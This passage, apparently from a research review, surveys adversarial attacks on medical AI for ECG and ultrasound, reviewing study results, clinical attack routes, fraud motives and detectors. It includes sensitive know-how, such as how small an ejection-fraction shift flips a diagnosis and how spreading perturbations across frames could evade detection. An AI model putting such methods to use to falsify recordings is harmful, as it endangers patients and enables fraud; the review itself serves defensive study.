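If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 76, the Dice coefficient is 0.76. That was the network's average on unaltered images.

Both attacks are black-box. The attacker submits an altered image, sees the outline the network returns, and keeps the alteration that does the most damage within 500 attempts. The first attack adds speckle-like grain, concentrated near the edge of the network's own outline. The second treats the image as a sum of waves and shifts those of medium wavelength, which disturbs the texture of the tissue. The speckle attack lowered the average Dice coefficient to 0.47, and the frequency attack to 0.65. Results varied widely between clips, with drops ranging from 0.04 to 0.78 under the speckle attack.

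Dietrich and McShannon then tried three defences that leave the trained network unchanged. The table gives the average Dice coefficient with each.

| Defence | No attack | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Averaging over five randomly rescaled and blurred copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Fixed blurring and noise filtering | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Weighted vote over five randomly altered copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

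The defences recovered between 28% and 36% of the overlap lost to the speckle attack and barely reduced performance on clean images. None of them produced a statistically significant gain against the frequency attack, but this result is inconclusive because, with only 31 images, the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting gains as small as those it observed. The attacker knew nothing about the defences, and an informed attacker might do better.

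The search also had an advantage that a real attacker would rarely have, because it measured its progress against the radiologist's correct outline. Dietrich and McShannon present the experiment as a worst-case stress test, and suggest that a real attacker could instead try to move the network's output away from its first answer.

It is also unclear whether the altered images would pass as normal, because no radiologist or sonographer (a specialist who performs ultrasound scans) judged them. Their structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, was 0.94 for the speckle attack and 0.82 for the frequency attack. The speckle attack changed some pixels by about 27% of the full brightness range, which is a lot by the standards of this field, even if the surrounding grain makes the change hard to see.

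The study doesn't show how much of the damage came from the search and how much from the noise. Both attacks generate random disturbances and keep the most damaging. Testing a single random disturbance of the same strength would show the effect of noise alone, but the paper reports no such control. Its comparison with SimBA, a generic black-box attack, doesn't separate the two effects either. SimBA lowered the Dice coefficient by only 0.01 with the same number of attempts, and Dietrich and McShannon take this as a sign that attacks designed for ultrasound work better. But SimBA's total perturbation (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) was 0.29, compared with 5.9 for the speckle attack, so it would be expected to do less damage whatever its design.

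Even so, the result is relevant to echocardiography, because EF models that outline the left ventricle also use greyscale ultrasound images. The ventricle may be harder to attack than a nodule, since its dark, blood-filled cavity contrasts with the wall around it.

An ultrasound scanner reconstructs its image from raw echoes, and an attacker may be able to alter that step instead of editing pixels. In 2020, Byra and colleagues attacked a fatty liver classifier this way. The altered image could look as if it came from slightly different scanner settings, so a detector that searches for added noise might miss it. Heart scanners also reconstruct their images from echoes, so a similar attack could work on echocardiogram models.

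### Blur, shadow and speckle in heart images

There is much more evidence about natural corruption. In *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views*, Orzeł-Łomozik, Łomozik and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell apart four views taken from the tip of the heart, which show two, three, four or five chambers (the "fifth" is the outflow to the aorta). They used 217 clips from one hospital and degraded the test images in steps. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of clips labelled correctly in each view, averaged over the four views, for which guessing gives 0.25.

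ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are versions of the same network design, with 18 and 34 layers. The edge-based method is an older technique that describes an image by the direction of its edges.

| Degradation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Edge-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.859 | 0.531 |
| Blur over 10 pixels | 0.482 | 0.678 | 0.553 |
| Blur over 20 pixels | 0.426 | 0.590 | 0.533 |
| Shadow setting 0.3 | 0.607 | 0.601 | 0.490 |
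| Shadow setting 0.7 (about 70% of image width) | 0.320 | 0.326 | 0.562 |
| Speckle setting 1.5 | 0.358 | 0.250 | 0.261 |
| Speckle setting 3.0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.261 |

The test set was small, with only 40 frames (about four clips) of the five-chamber view, which counts for a quarter of the score. Misreading one of those clips lowers balanced accuracy by about 0.06, so the small differences between the two networks under shadow mean little. The fall from 0.885 to 0.320 is far too large for a few misread clips to explain.

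The speckle results are harder to interpret because the paper gives conflicting upper limits for its speckle scale. The limit is about 3 in one passage but 0.20 in another, because nearly all tissue boundaries disappear above 0.20. If both passages refer to the same scale, even the mildest speckle tested, 0.5, made the images unreadable for a clinician, so the network's failures on them were not adversarial errors.

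The edge-based method did poorly on clean images, but even the widest shadow didn't lower its score. Orzeł-Łomozik and colleagues suggest that the deep networks rely more on fine texture and contrast, which blur and shadow disrupt. If so, attacks that use speckle-type perturbations are also a concern, because they change fine texture. But results from one weak method on about 43 test clips are little evidence for this explanation.

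Some individual failures resemble adversarial examples even when average performance barely changes. A 2.5-pixel blur on images 256 pixels wide lowered ResNet-34's AUC for separating the views from 0.976 to 0.971, a difference that could be chance. But in one two-chamber clip, the same blur cut the probability of the correct view by 0.89, and the network labelled the clip as three-chamber. The researchers describe even a blur twice as long as minor probe movement. A mild change that was not designed to fool the network can therefore cause a confident error in a single patient.

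EF models have held up much better under simulated damage. Munim and colleagues simulated three levels of attenuation and three widths of shadow. On average across these, EF error rose by 16.8% of its original value for EchoPrime and 3.7% for PanEcho, both earlier models, and by 2.3% for the largest of their own models. Under the widest shadow, average error rose from 4.87 to 5.78 percentage points for EchoPrime and from 3.97 to 4.07 for their own model.

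Munim and colleagues credit the way their model learns. During training it is given part of a video and predicts its own internal summary of the hidden parts, rather than their pixels. Random speckle is impossible to predict, so the model should learn to give it little weight. In a fairer test, they trained two networks of the same design on the same videos, one to predict summaries and the other to reconstruct pixels. Predicting summaries clearly improved accuracy, with an EF error of 5.76 points on clean videos compared with 8.52 for the pixel network. It did not clearly improve robustness, because on damaged videos the pixel network's error rose by only 0.5%, compared with 2.3% for the summary network. Munim and colleagues say the pixel network was already too inaccurate for the damage to make much difference. A small rise in error is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the model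 was accurate to begin with.

The two studies differ too much to show that estimating EF is more robust than recognising views. The view networks were trained on fewer than 200 heart clips, while Munim and colleagues' largest model was trained on 18 million videos. One study also simulated shadows by replacing a cone of the image with near-black noise, while the other dimmed a soft-edged vertical band.

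### The right heart from the wrong angle

A sonographer can also produce a misleading image by holding the probe slightly out of place. Duffy, Christensen and Ouyang (2023), in *Leveraging 3D Echocardiograms to Evaluate AI Model Performance in Predicting Cardiac Function*, simulated this misplacement with more than 1,300 three-dimensional scans. A 3D scan records a whole block of tissue, so software can later cut a flat image from it at any angle. The researchers trained a network to find the best four-chamber slice, then rotated or shifted the cut and ran EchoNet-Dynamic, a widely used EF model, on the resulting images.

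The average EF error was 7.3 points on the best slice. It rose to 10.9 when the slice was rotated and 14.7 when it was moved sideways through the heart. Part of the 7.3-point error probably comes from the 3D scans, which have fewer frames per second and less detail than the 2D videos the model was trained on.

When the view was poor, EchoNet-Dynamic tended to return an EF slightly below the average of about 55% in its training data. It therefore overestimated EF in patients whose true value was under 30%, making severe heart failure look milder than it was. This kind of error can happen without an attacker, and it would be hard to detect because the reported EF would look unremarkable.

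Duffy and colleagues also tilted the slice so that it missed the tip of the ventricle, a common mistake called foreshortening. People who trace the ventricle on such an image usually overestimate EF, but the model underestimated it. The researchers infer that the model doesn't measure volumes as a sonographer would, and they suspect that it estimates EF from the overall amount of movement in the image. If they are right, an attacker could change the estimate by altering apparent movement far from the ventricle's edge, and a clinician who checked the outline would see nothing wrong.

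However, none of these tests can show whether a small perturbation would mislead the same models. A wide shadow or a bad angle is easy to see and may remove information that a human reader also needs. A model that fails on such an image won't necessarily fail on one that looks normal.

Good results on corrupted images aren't conclusive either. The cardiology review warns that robustness to random noise doesn't imply robustness to adversarial perturbations, and Goodfellow and colleagues saw this in the digit networks they trained on noise. Munim and colleagues' largest model could be unaffected by almost every natural shadow and still have a gradient that an attacker can use.

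### How far an ejection fraction has to move

Because EF is a number, an attack on an EF model can succeed without producing an absurd answer. Suppose the left ventricle holds 120 ml when full and 74 ml after it contracts:

EF = (120 − 74) / 120 = 38.3%

If the model reads the smaller volume 5% too low, as 70.3 ml, the result is

EF = (120 − 70.3) / 120 = 41.4%

The patient's ejection fraction is now above 40%, so the label changes from "reduced" to "mildly reduced". Any reading below 72 ml would change the label, so an error of about 2.7% is enough.

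The change to the outline is tiny. If the ventricle appears to shrink by the same proportion in every direction, a 5% loss of volume needs only a 1.7% loss in length and width, which is less than two pixels on a ventricle 100 pixels long. The altered outline would still have a Dice coefficient of about 0.98 with the original. The speckle attack on the thyroid network did far more damage than this, but the disturbance was in a random direction, so it doesn't show that an attacker could produce a small change in a chosen direction.

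The attacker does have to treat the full and the contracted ventricle differently. If the model reads both volumes 5% too low, the errors cancel and the EF stays at 38.3%. When only the smaller volume is wrong, by a share r, the EF changes by

change in EF = r × (1 − EF)

For r = 5%, the change is 2 points in a heart with an EF of 60% and 4 points in one with an EF of 20%, so the same error in the outline has a larger effect in a weaker heart.

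A shift of 3.1 points is smaller than the average error of even the most accurate model that Munim and colleagues tested, so nobody could tell from the altered value alone that it was wrong. But an attacker can shift every patient's value in the same direction, whereas ordinary errors go in both directions and partly cancel over many patients.

### Would speckle hide the change, or movement expose it?

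Dietrich and McShannon point out that ultrasound images are full of speckle, which varies from frame to frame and may make a subtle change hard to see. Extra grain on an already grainy heart wall has an innocent explanation, as did the small changes in the ECGadv traces. But speckle probably doesn't hide an attack completely. Orzeł-Łomozik and colleagues note that real speckle forms patterns that depend on the tissue and the physics of the scan, and that simple simulated noise lacks them. An experienced sonographer might notice the difference, and a statistical test might do so more reliably. As far as is known, no published experiment has tested either on altered heart videos.

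The heart's movement makes adversarial noise harder to hide in a video. The speckle pattern travels with the muscle for a short time, and cardiologists use this to track how the wall moves. Noise computed separately for each frame would flicker, while the heart would visibly move beneath noise that stayed fixed on the screen. The thyroid attack avoided this problem by changing only the middle frame of each clip, and Dietrich and McShannon did not test whether the outlines agreed from one frame to the next. An attacker who expected such a check could make the perturbation change gradually over time, as Han and colleagues did along the ECG trace.

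A detector could also check the volumes for sudden changes between frames. In the example above, the ventricle loses 46 ml as it contracts. If that takes about 0.3 seconds and the video has 24 frames per second, the volume falls by an average of roughly 6 ml per frame. The false reduction of 3.7 ml is smaller than this normal change, so a simple limit on the change between frames would miss it. The volume levels off near the end of the contraction, so a sudden drop in a single frame would stand out there. It would be much less obvious if the attacker spread the reduction over several neighbouring frames.

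This check needs a model that outlines the ventricle in every frame, and a model that estimates EF directly may not do that. Comparing several heartbeats within the clip would help only if the perturbation affected some beats more than others. Comparing the clip with a second view of the same ventricle is better, because the attacker would have to alter both recordings and make the two false estimates agree.

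## Could an altered recording reach a model in real care?

An altered recording could reach a model in real care, most plausibly through someone who already handles the recordings or devices. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers edited recordings on their own computers and gave them directly to the network. In a clinic, an attacker needs an opportunity to make the change, and the change must survive any later processing by devices and software.

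### Where an attacker could make the change

The table lists five places, in the order in which a recording passes through them.

| Place | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker knows about the recording | What the change must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode | Contact with the electrodes or wires, or a transmitter close by | Nothing about heartbeats still to come | Electronic filters, conversion to numbers, all later software |
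| Device | Control of its hardware or software, for example during manufacture or maintenance | Each heartbeat as it arrives | Any processing after the altered step |
| Wireless link | The ability to replace data in transit without failing a security check | The part intercepted so far | Processing on the phone or server |
| Stored file | An account that can edit recordings | The whole recording | Conversion when software opens the file |
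| Cloud service | An account that can submit recordings | The whole recording and the service's answers | The service's own processing |

Attacks on stored files or cloud services most closely resemble the published experiments, because the attacker has the whole recording and can compute a small perturbation for it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a cardiologist who alters a patient's ECG to mislead an insurer's checking software. They also describe an outsider who intercepts recordings on their way from a wearable patch to a cloud service. Properly designed encryption should stop the outsider but not the cardiologist.

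An attacker who interferes at the electrode has to prepare the perturbation before the heartbeats arrive, so it must work on almost any heartbeat, which usually makes it larger. The attacker may not need to touch the patient. Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Kune and colleagues disturbed the readings of cardiac devices with low-power electromagnetic waves. The waves distorted the signal but were not designed to produce a particular diagnosis, and Chen and colleagues lacked the equipment to test them together with a perturbation prepared in advance.

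Hospital storage is sometimes poorly protected. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 investigation by the security company CybelAngel, which found more than 45 million medical images that anyone could view, on over 2,000 servers in 67 countries. The paper adds that DICOM, the format heart scanners use, dates from before cybersecurity was a concern. But an outsider who can view an image cannot necessarily replace it, and the investigation is now six years old.

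### Filtering, resampling and compression

While computing each universal perturbation, Chen and colleagues simulated filtering by removing frequencies below 0.05 Hz, where slow drift lies, and at 50 and 60 Hz, where mains electricity interferes. They then filtered the finished perturbation, using either the same filter or a combination of two filters common in ECG processing, before adding it to other recordings. The attack's average success rate stayed above 97% in both cases.

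This was a mild test, because both filters kept most frequencies. The hand-held recorder used for the PhysioNet competition keeps only those from 0.5 to 40 Hz. A filter like that would round off the square steps of an ordinary PGD perturbation, but a smooth perturbation like SAP could pass almost unchanged if most of its energy lies at a few hertz.

The same reasoning applies to resampling. A signal with 300 samples per second can represent any frequency below 150 Hz, so converting a recording from 500 to 300 samples per second barely affects a 5 Hz wave. Rounding also does little to prevent an attack. The hand-held recorder stores 16 bits over a range of 10 millivolts, so one step is about 0.15 microvolts, and a 10-microvolt perturbation spans about 65 steps.

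The effect of lossy compression, which discards fine detail to save space, is harder to predict, and Chen and colleagues did not test it. For echocardiograms, software also shrinks each frame. If it does so by averaging blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, this reduces independent random changes to about a tenth of their size, but a change shared by the whole block keeps its full size. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can allow for it when computing the gradient, as Han and colleagues did with smoothing. This reasoning rests only on arithmetic, and experiments on heart ultrasound would have to confirm it.

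### An injection test on a volunteer

In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) added perturbations to a person's ECG while recording it. They targeted a network that classifies each heartbeat separately. Its classes include normal beats, supraventricular premature beats (which start above the ventricles) and ventricular premature beats (which start in the ventricles).

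The researchers prepared one short waveform to imitate each kind of premature beat, with full knowledge of the network's weights. In simplified form, they chose the waveform b that maximised

average of log P(target class | heartbeat + shifted b) − λ · (strength of b at frequencies that the filter removes)

The average covers many heartbeats of every class and many shifts in time, so b should work on any beat without exact timing. The second term penalises any part of the waveform that a 0.5–50 Hz filter would remove, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers also limited the waveform's height, because a tall waveform can make heartbeat-detection software count beats that do not exist.

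In simulation, the supraventricular waveform succeeded 65.4% of the time and the ventricular one 56.2%. The physical test used one volunteer with no known heart disorder. The researchers ran ten two-minute trials with each waveform, making 40 injections per trial, and ten two-minute trials without injections.

The network labelled an average of 11.6 beats per trial as supraventricular without injection and 16.4 with the supraventricular waveform, an increase of 4.8 beats from 40 injections, or 12%. With the ventricular waveform, it labelled an average of 3.1 beats per trial as ventricular, or 8%. At the simulated success rates, there would have been about 26 false supraventricular beats and 22 false ventricular beats. The supraventricular result is weak evidence, because the network already mislabelled many of this volunteer's beats. The ventricular effect is small but clearer, because the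 network labelled no beats as ventricular without injection.

These rates measure how often the injection produced the chosen label. The ventricular waveform was much better at disrupting the classifier than at producing that label. It sent about 45 beats per trial into classes that were neither normal nor ventricular, compared with about 12 without an injection.

The waveforms were also conspicuous, at about 19% and 40% of the full height of a heartbeat. Ono and colleagues accept that an ECG specialist who looked at the trace could become suspicious. They conclude that the most likely attacker is a hospital staff member with access to both the device and the details of the model.

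The group published a later study in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems* in January 2026. *Adversarial Beats*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, gives a success rate of 42.1% for faking seven ventricular beats a minute. The hypothetical attacker is a patient trying to support a false insurance claim for cardiomyopathy (a disease of the heart muscle) caused by extra beats.

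The 42.1% figure is unconfirmed and does not come from the 2021 experiment. The summary omits how many people or attempts the figure covers and whether it counts whole attempts or single beats. If each attempt has an independent 42.1% chance of reaching seven false beats a minute, a patient who tried three times would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. That calculation does not apply if 42.1% is the share of injected beats that the network mislabelled. Doctors normally diagnose cardiomyopathy with imaging as well, so a false ECG alone might not be enough for a diagnosis.

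### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker without the model's weights can still learn from its outputs. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli attacked a rhythm classifier that was about 91% accurate on the PhysioNet recordings. They used an existing method, HopSkipJumpAttack, which needs only the model's final diagnosis, not its probabilities.

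The method starts with the recording to be altered, x, and a real recording z that already has a different diagnosis. It mixes the two:

blend = α · x + (1 − α) · z

A larger α makes the blend look more like x. The attacker tries different values of α to find the blend closest to x that still receives the wrong diagnosis. The attacker then tests small random changes to that blend to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong diagnosis, moves the blend in that direction, and blends the result with x again. Each test is one submission to the model, called a query.

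Because z has the wrong diagnosis from the start, the attack always has an altered recording that fools the model. Its success depends on how close that recording gets to the original within the permitted number of queries. The table gives this distance as the square root of the summed squared changes.

| Query limit | Recordings | Median distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
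| 5,000 | 97 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

For a 30-second recording of 9,000 samples, dividing by √9,000 gives the typical change at one sample. The median is about 0.45 at the lowest query limit and 0.21 at the highest. The paper gives no unit. If the network received recordings scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a change of 0.21 would be substantial, at about a fifth of the ECG's typical variation.

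Nemoto and colleagues judged the closest examples practically indistinguishable from the originals. They thought a reader could dismiss the median examples at the two highest limits as ordinary noise unless the original was next to them. No cardiologist checked either judgement.

Thousands of queries should be easy to notice. Few patients need more than a handful of ECGs, and submitting 15,000 queries at one per second takes more than four hours. Nemoto and colleagues suggest limiting queries per patient or per user, but they warn that an attacker could use several accounts and that strict limits could shut out patients who need the service.

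### Borrowing a similar model

An attacker who relies on transfer from a substitute model does not need to query the target model. Bortsova and colleagues measured how similarity between the substitute and target models affects transfer, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, but they included no heart data.

One factor was pretraining, which means starting from a network already trained on other data, here the everyday photographs of ImageNet, instead of from random weights. The table shows the target model's AUC, a measure of how well it separated images with disease from those without. An AUC of 0 means the model gave every healthy image a higher disease score than every diseased one.

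| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both random, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
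| Both random, same design, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Both random, different designs and training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range. To test whether noise alone could explain the drop in AUC, the researchers shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels. The shuffled versions lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes.

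Attacks on retina and X-ray models did much more damage when the attacker's model and the target had both been pretrained on ImageNet, even if their designs differed. On lymph node images, shared pretraining made attacks less damaging. Pretraining had not improved accuracy on those images, and Bortsova and colleagues suggest that models stay similar when they keep useful features from the pretraining they share.

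Training the target and substitute models on different images gave some protection when both started from random weights. The experiment probably understates this protection, because the researchers split a single collection at random, whereas a company's private recordings may come from other hospitals and machines. When both models were pretrained, the protection from separate training images varied. Bortsova and colleagues attacked target models trained on small collections, using substitutes of the same design. The retina model's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13, but the chest X-ray model's fell only from 0.69 to 0.58 and the lymph node model's from 0.79 to 0.73.

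The retina result matters for heart models because developers increasingly adapt public foundation models to their own recordings, and an attacker could start from the same public model. It is not yet known whether this makes attacks on ECG and echocardiogram models transfer as well as those on retina models did.

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to keep designs and training data private and to avoid standard components where they can, but to publish how they evaluate their systems. But giving up pretraining would have lowered the retina model's AUC on unaltered images from 0.94 to 0.86, which would harm patients even if no one attacked the system.

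### Who would gain

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argue that many people have a financial motive to attack medical models. In the United States, payment often depends on the diagnostic codes that a hospital or doctor submits. Some providers submit codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies, so insurers demand test results as proof. Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to start requiring a model's confirmation of some diagnoses. A provider could then alter a recording so that the model confirmed a costly condition, and a dishonest insurer could alter one so that the model missed the condition, to avoid paying.

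One estimate is that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Fraud is clearly common, but this does not show that fraudsters would choose adversarial examples, which take more skill than entering a false billing code. The argument that fraud would motivate these attacks also depends on a prediction that insurers will rely on models for payment decisions.

Someone might also alter recordings to make a drug look effective in a trial. Regulators increasingly accept measurements from medical images as evidence that a drug works, and Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of up to $1.67 billion for cancer drugs four years after approval. In a heart failure trial, an attacker could raise the measured EF of treated patients by two or three points, which would look like a modest benefit from the drug. In a properly blinded trial, though, the attacker would first have to find out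 which patients received the drug.

Ono and colleagues suggest that a patient might hide an arrhythmia to avoid paying for treatment, and that hospital staff might fake one to sell unnecessary procedures.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a policy article by Finlayson and several co-authors in *Science*, extends the concern to text, pointing out that carefully chosen synonyms in a patient's notes could fool a hypothetical model that estimates opioid risk. Harvard Law School quotes the article's warning that people might influence medical systems in "subtle, impactful, and sometimes ethically ambiguous ways". For example, a doctor who sincerely believes a patient needs treatment might alter a borderline recording to get an insurer to pay for it, and may not consider this fraud.

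### Is the threat realistic?

Clinical systems are closed, which is a reason to doubt that an attack would succeed. Outsiders do not have the weights, cannot submit thousands of recordings and may not know which model a hospital uses. Bortsova and colleagues found partial support for this doubt in black-box tests, where perturbations became visible before the attacks reached their full effect. They conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack under those conditions.

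But a closed system gives little protection against insiders, who have most of the motives described above. Finlayson and colleagues also expect many designs to become public, because developers publish their methods to win approval from regulators and reviewers. Once someone finds a weakness, it may last for years, because hospitals change their software slowly. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most US hospitals still used diagnostic codes from 1978, although the replacement had appeared in 1990.

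A harder objection is that anyone who can edit a file could also replace it. Swapping a healthy person's ECG for one from someone with AF needs no gradients, and it would fool a cardiologist as well as the model. Finlayson et al. and Chen et al. both reply that medical recordings are almost as individual as fingerprints. Software could compare a new ECG with the patient's earlier ones and reject it if it came from someone else. An adversarial perturbation leaves the individual features largely intact, so the altered recording should pass this check.

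This reply works only if a hospital or insurer makes the comparison, and a new patient has no earlier recording to compare. Identity checks can also fail. In *Broken Hearted* (2017), Eberz, Paoletti and colleagues fooled a wristband that recognises its wearer by ECG. A patient's own recording from a previous year would pass an identity check, so someone could use it to hide a new arrhythmia unless the software also looked for duplicates.

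An attacker with enough access could change the diagnosis in the patient's file directly. Adversarial examples are therefore most useful to someone who controls the recording but not the result, such as a clinic that must send its ECGs to an insurer's model. Bortsova and colleagues argue that this kind of fraud could be harder to detect than a false code, because the recording belongs to the right patient and the model's output appears to support the claim.

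Human review considerably reduces the threat, because a cardiologist who reads the trace independently should catch the model's mistake. It protects less if the cardiologist sees the model's answer first and trusts it. Finlayson and colleagues note that specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so an attacker who altered only those would be hard to catch even with expert review. Borderline cases also tend to need the smallest perturbations.

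All the attacks on diagnostic models described here are experiments. When the *Science* article appeared in March 2019, the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". That statement is more than seven years old and was about adversarial examples in general. A lack of reported attacks on heart models would be weak evidence that none had happened, because a wrong answer on a normal-looking recording resembles an ordinary model error, so a hospital that does not check for attacks has little reason to suspect one.

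## What traces of an attack can a detector find?

An attack can leave traces in the network's intermediate values, in the stability of its answer, and in the recording itself. A detector computes a suspicion score from one or more of these traces. To choose the threshold for an alarm, developers usually score clean recordings not used in training and accept a fixed share of false alarms. With 1,000 such recordings and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score that only 50 of them exceed. This step needs no attacked recordings, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the detector will catch.

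### Unusual internal features

Each layer of a neural network computes new values from those of the previous layer. The values in a late layer are the network's features, written z(x) for a recording x. Recordings with the same diagnosis usually have similar features. An attack that makes the network classify a normal ECG as AF has to move the ECG's features away from those of normal recordings, possibly into a region that real AF recordings rarely occupy.

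Kernel density (KD) measures how crowded that region is:

KD(x) = average of exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²)

The average covers the training recordings x′ of the class the network predicted, and σ sets how fast a recording's contribution fades with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and there are three training recordings. KD is 0.50 if their features lie at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from those of x, but 0.01 if the distances are 2, 2 and 3. The detector raises an alarm when KD falls below the threshold.

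Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance:

LID(x) = −1 / [average of log(rᵢ / rₙ)]

Here r₁ to rₙ are the distances from x to its n nearest neighbours, from closest to farthest, measured in the features of one layer. If the neighbours lie along a line, doubling the radius around x doubles the number of neighbours inside it. If they lie on a flat sheet, the number quadruples. LID estimates the number of dimensions from this growth. With distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, LID is about 1.7. With distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is about 8.5, because all the neighbours are almost equally far away. A high LID suggests that the input may have been attacked. The detector computes one LID value for each layer, and a simple classifier combines these values into a score.

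The Mahalanobis distance compares the features with their average μ for the predicted class and allows for how much each one normally varies:

M(x)² = (z(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ)

Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how much each feature varies and how much the features vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each feature's deviation by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and both deviate by 0.5. The first adds 0.25 to the sum and the second adds 25, so M is about 5. A small shift in a feature that normally varies little can therefore trigger an alarm.

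All three scores depend on the features of one particular network, so a hospital that updates its classifier has to fit the detector again.

### Are attacks on medical images easy to detect?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that detectors could identify attacks on medical images surprisingly well from a network's internal features. They trained a separate 50-layer network on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions to sort each collection into two classes, such as benign and malignant. They then tested four white-box attacks, including FGSM and PGD. PGD cut the networks' accuracy from 88–94% to below 1% while changing each pixel by no more than 1/255 of the brightness range.

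The researchers tested KD and LID. (Their printed KD formula lacks the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since without it the score would rise with distance.) They also tested a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on the features, and another standard classifier on a coarsely rounded version of them. All four detectors learned from clean and attacked images. The table gives each detector's lowest AUC across the four attacks.

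| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.942 | 0.784 | 0.648 |
| Features with a random forest | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Rounded features | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.865 |

The paper's main claim, an AUC above 0.98 against every attack, is correct for KD and the random forest but not for every detector that uses internal features, since LID was not much better than guessing against one attack on skin images. Wherever the attacks gave different results, FGSM was the hardest to detect, although it is the crudest of the four and damaged the classifiers least. A detector that catches the strongest attacks may therefore miss a weaker one.

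Ma and colleagues compared these results with photographs of everyday objects, on which similar detectors often have an AUC below 0.80. They mapped the parts of each image that most influenced the network's answer. In a picture of a cat, an attack moved the most influential area from the ear to the face, so it stayed on the cat, but in medical images the area moved from the lesion to parts irrelevant to the diagnosis. The features of a medical image are also simple and tend to be active in only a small region, so a distortion elsewhere stands out.

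This explanation is plausible for a disease that occupies one spot, but the evidence for it is a handful of example images. It may not apply to ECGs, because the irregular timing of AF runs through the whole trace and leaves few irrelevant stretches for an attack to disturb.

Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Ma and colleagues trained a detector on one attack and tested it on the other three, with an AUC of 1.000 each time. But they drew the training and test examples from the same images, so the detector had already seen the clean version of every test image. The ordinary tests used separate images for training and testing, but the skin test set held only 107. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 107 clean images, its actual false-alarm rate could be nearly 3%. All the attacks targeted only the classifier, and the researchers expect that attacks designed for medical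 images could be harder to detect.

### Does the answer survive a small change?

A second kind of detector changes the input slightly and runs the classifier again. The change might be smoothing, compression or coarser rounding. A clean recording should keep its diagnosis, while an adversarial example may lose the fine pattern that produced the error. If T(x) is the changed recording and pₖ is the probability of diagnosis k, one possible score is

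s(x) = |p₁(x) − p₁(T(x))| + |p₂(x) − p₂(T(x))| + …

The score runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when the classifier moves from complete confidence in one diagnosis to complete confidence in another. Suppose a network gives an ECG a 95% probability of AF and a 2% probability of being normal, and smoothing changes these to 22% and 70%. These two changes alone add up to 1.41. On a clean recording, smoothing might lower the probability of the main diagnosis from 90% to 87%, for a total score of about 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 would separate these two recordings, although a clean recording close to the boundary between two diagnoses could also exceed it.

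Smooth adversarial perturbations (SAPs) are a serious problem for this method on ECGs because the attack already accounts for smoothing. Smoothing the ECG would probably change the classifier's answer very little. It should work better against ordinary PGD, but nobody can tell from a recording which attack to expect.

The thyroid experiment by Dietrich and McShannon suggests a possible way to detect attacks on ultrasound images. Filtering recovered part of the accuracy lost to the speckle attack and barely lowered it on clean images, so a detector could filter each image and measure how far the outline moves. Filtering barely changed accuracy under the frequency attack, so those outlines may have moved too little to reveal the attack. The experiment does not show how well such a detector would work, because it compared every outline with a radiologist's rather than with the outline before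 filtering.

A detector can compare one model's outputs for two versions of a recording. It can also compare several models' outputs for the same recording, as Wiedeman and Wang's ensembles do.

### Rebuilding the recording

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a recording into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. If developers train it only on clean recordings, it should rebuild those well and make larger errors on recordings unlike them. The score is the average squared difference between the recording and its reconstruction R(x):

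E(x) = average of (xᵢ − R(x)ᵢ)²

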